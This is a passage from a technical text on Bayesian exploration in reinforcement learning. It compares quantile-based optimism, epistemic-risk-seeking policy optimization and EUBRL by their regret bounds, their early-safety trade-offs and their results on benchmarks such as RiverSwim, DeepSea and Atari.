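2. Compute the quantile for every state-action pair.
3. Solve the frozen recursion with these quantiles by value iteration, estimating each quantile from posterior samples.
4. Follow the resulting policy. After each step, continue with probability $\gamma$, and otherwise return to the first step.

The random stopping rule makes the expected total reward in a period equal to the discounted reward. The posterior stays fixed within each period, so the agent's plan does not account for the value of information. Optimizing a quantile above one half gives the agent another reason to explore, because it favors policies with uncertain returns.

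With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, the Bayesian regret is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\gamma\sqrt{\big(1-\ln(1-\alpha_{\min})\big)\,SAT} \;+\; \delta\,SA\sqrt{T} \;+\; \frac{SA}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, once $T \ge S^2A$. Bayesian regret is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so the bound does not guarantee good performance in any particular one.

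The main step of the proof shows that the computed value becomes an overestimate of the true optimum. For each state-action pair, the posterior probability that the true expected next-state value exceeds the quantile is at most $1-\alpha_k(s,a)$. The relative visit counts add up to $SA$, so the probability that this happens for at least one pair is at most $\delta SA\ln(2k)/\sqrt{k}$. This bound tends to zero slowly. With 16 states, four actions and $\delta = 1$, it drops below 1 only after about 840,000 periods.

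The second term of the regret bound is the extra regret from early caution, and it grows with $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 1/\sqrt{SA}$ keeps this term in proportion to the first, and Song and colleagues suggest this setting for users who do not need extra protection early on. The table shows the effect of this choice on the same problem, where $1/\sqrt{SA}$ is 1/8, with $\alpha_{\min} = 0.2$.

| Period k | δ = 1, average pair | δ = 1, a quarter of average visits | δ = 1/8, average pair |
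|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | – | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

With $\delta = 1/8$, the agent is already optimistic about an average pair in the first period. Even with $\delta = 1$, protection against untried actions is brief, because the quantile for an untried action rises above one half once the average count exceeds about 2.1, which takes roughly a hundred steps in this problem. The lowest quantiles then apply to the pairs the agent has visited most, where the posterior is narrow and caution makes little difference. Lasting protection from unfamiliar actions requires a much larger $\delta$, which brings higher regret.

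The adaptive agent had less regret than posterior sampling in both RiverSwim tests and in FrozenLake, and in RiverSwim it also reached the right end sooner. In FrozenLake, Song and colleagues measured early safety by the value that each policy exceeds with 90 per cent posterior probability, and the adaptive agent generally had the highest. That is encouraging, but FrozenLake's random restarts make exploration easier than it would be in many problems where safety matters.

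### Seeking epistemic risk

A more direct remedy reverses the sign of the aversion. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, values an uncertain quantity $X$ at

$$\tau \log E\big[e^{X/\tau}\big], \qquad \tau > 0.$$

This is the entropic risk measure with $\beta = -1/\tau$. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $m + \sigma^2/(2\tau)$, so greater uncertainty raises the value. The agent adds the bonus $\sigma^2/(2\tau)$ to every reward, where $\sigma$ measures only epistemic uncertainty, and plans with the posterior mean transition probabilities. It still plans as if the posterior will not change, and the bonus stands in for the value of information.

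In the arm example with equal priors, the agent tries the unknown arm if $\tau$ is below about 0.88. It does so even with one round left, when it can no longer use what it learns.

The algorithm tunes $\tau$ instead of fixing it. The objective also includes $\tau H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how randomly it acts. The algorithm chooses the policy to maximise the total and $\tau$ to minimise it. If $\sigma$ and $H$ are the same throughout, the best $\tau$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{2H}$, and the combined bonus is $\sigma\sqrt{2H}$. If $\sigma$ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits, the bonus shrinks at the same rate. O'Donoghue proves a Bayesian regret bound of order $\sigma_0\sqrt{SAT}$ for the exact solution, up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma_0$ is the uncertainty after one visit. The practical version, which adjusts a neural network and $\tau$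 together by gradient steps, has no such guarantee.

The risk-seeking method explores effectively in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent finds the reward only by moving right at every step. An agent that moves at random needs exponentially more episodes as the grid gets deeper. A standard actor-critic method solved depths up to about 14 within 100,000 episodes. Adding a simple uncertainty bonus extended this to about 50, and the risk-seeking method solved depth 100 without a clear loss of performance. In a longer test at depth 250, it reached the goal in 99 of 100 runs. On 57 Atari games, it needed about 1.8 times fewer frames to match the best median score of a comparable actor-critic agent.

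The method provides no safety early in learning. At $\tau = 0.5$, an arm with a fixed reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 is valued at 0.717, while an arm with a fixed reward that is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 is valued at 0.510, so the agent prefers the arm that might never give a reward. This preference does little harm in DeepSea, where a failed attempt wastes one episode. If the uncertain action could destroy a robot, the same bonus would still draw the agent towards it.

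### Letting uncertainty replace the reward

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, also freeze the posterior and plan with its mean model. They object to simply adding a bonus to the estimated reward, since the estimate itself is unreliable when data are scarce. Their agent uses a weighted average,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \big(1-P_U(s,a)\big)\,\bar r(s,a) + P_U(s,a)\,\mathcal{E}(s,a),$$

where $\bar r$ is the estimated reward, $\mathcal{E}$ is the epistemic uncertainty about rewards and transitions, and $P_U$ is that uncertainty divided by its maximum. If the uncertainty shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits, the estimated reward has half the weight after four visits and 90 per cent after a hundred.

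For a discounted problem with an infinite horizon, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors. For large $T$ this matches the best rate that any algorithm can achieve. Unlike the bounds of Song and colleagues and of O'Donoghue, it holds with high probability in each environment, not only on average over a prior. Ma and Lee also bound the number of steps at which the policy is noticeably worse than the best one, and that bound is close to optimal too.

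The weighting removes a different early safeguard. With an added bonus, an action that the agent already expects to be harmful still starts at a disadvantage. With the weighting, $P_U$ is 1 at maximum uncertainty, so the expected reward has no influence. A designer who knows that an action is dangerous would have to encode that knowledge as a narrow prior, which lowers $P_U$ from the start, or forbid the action outright.
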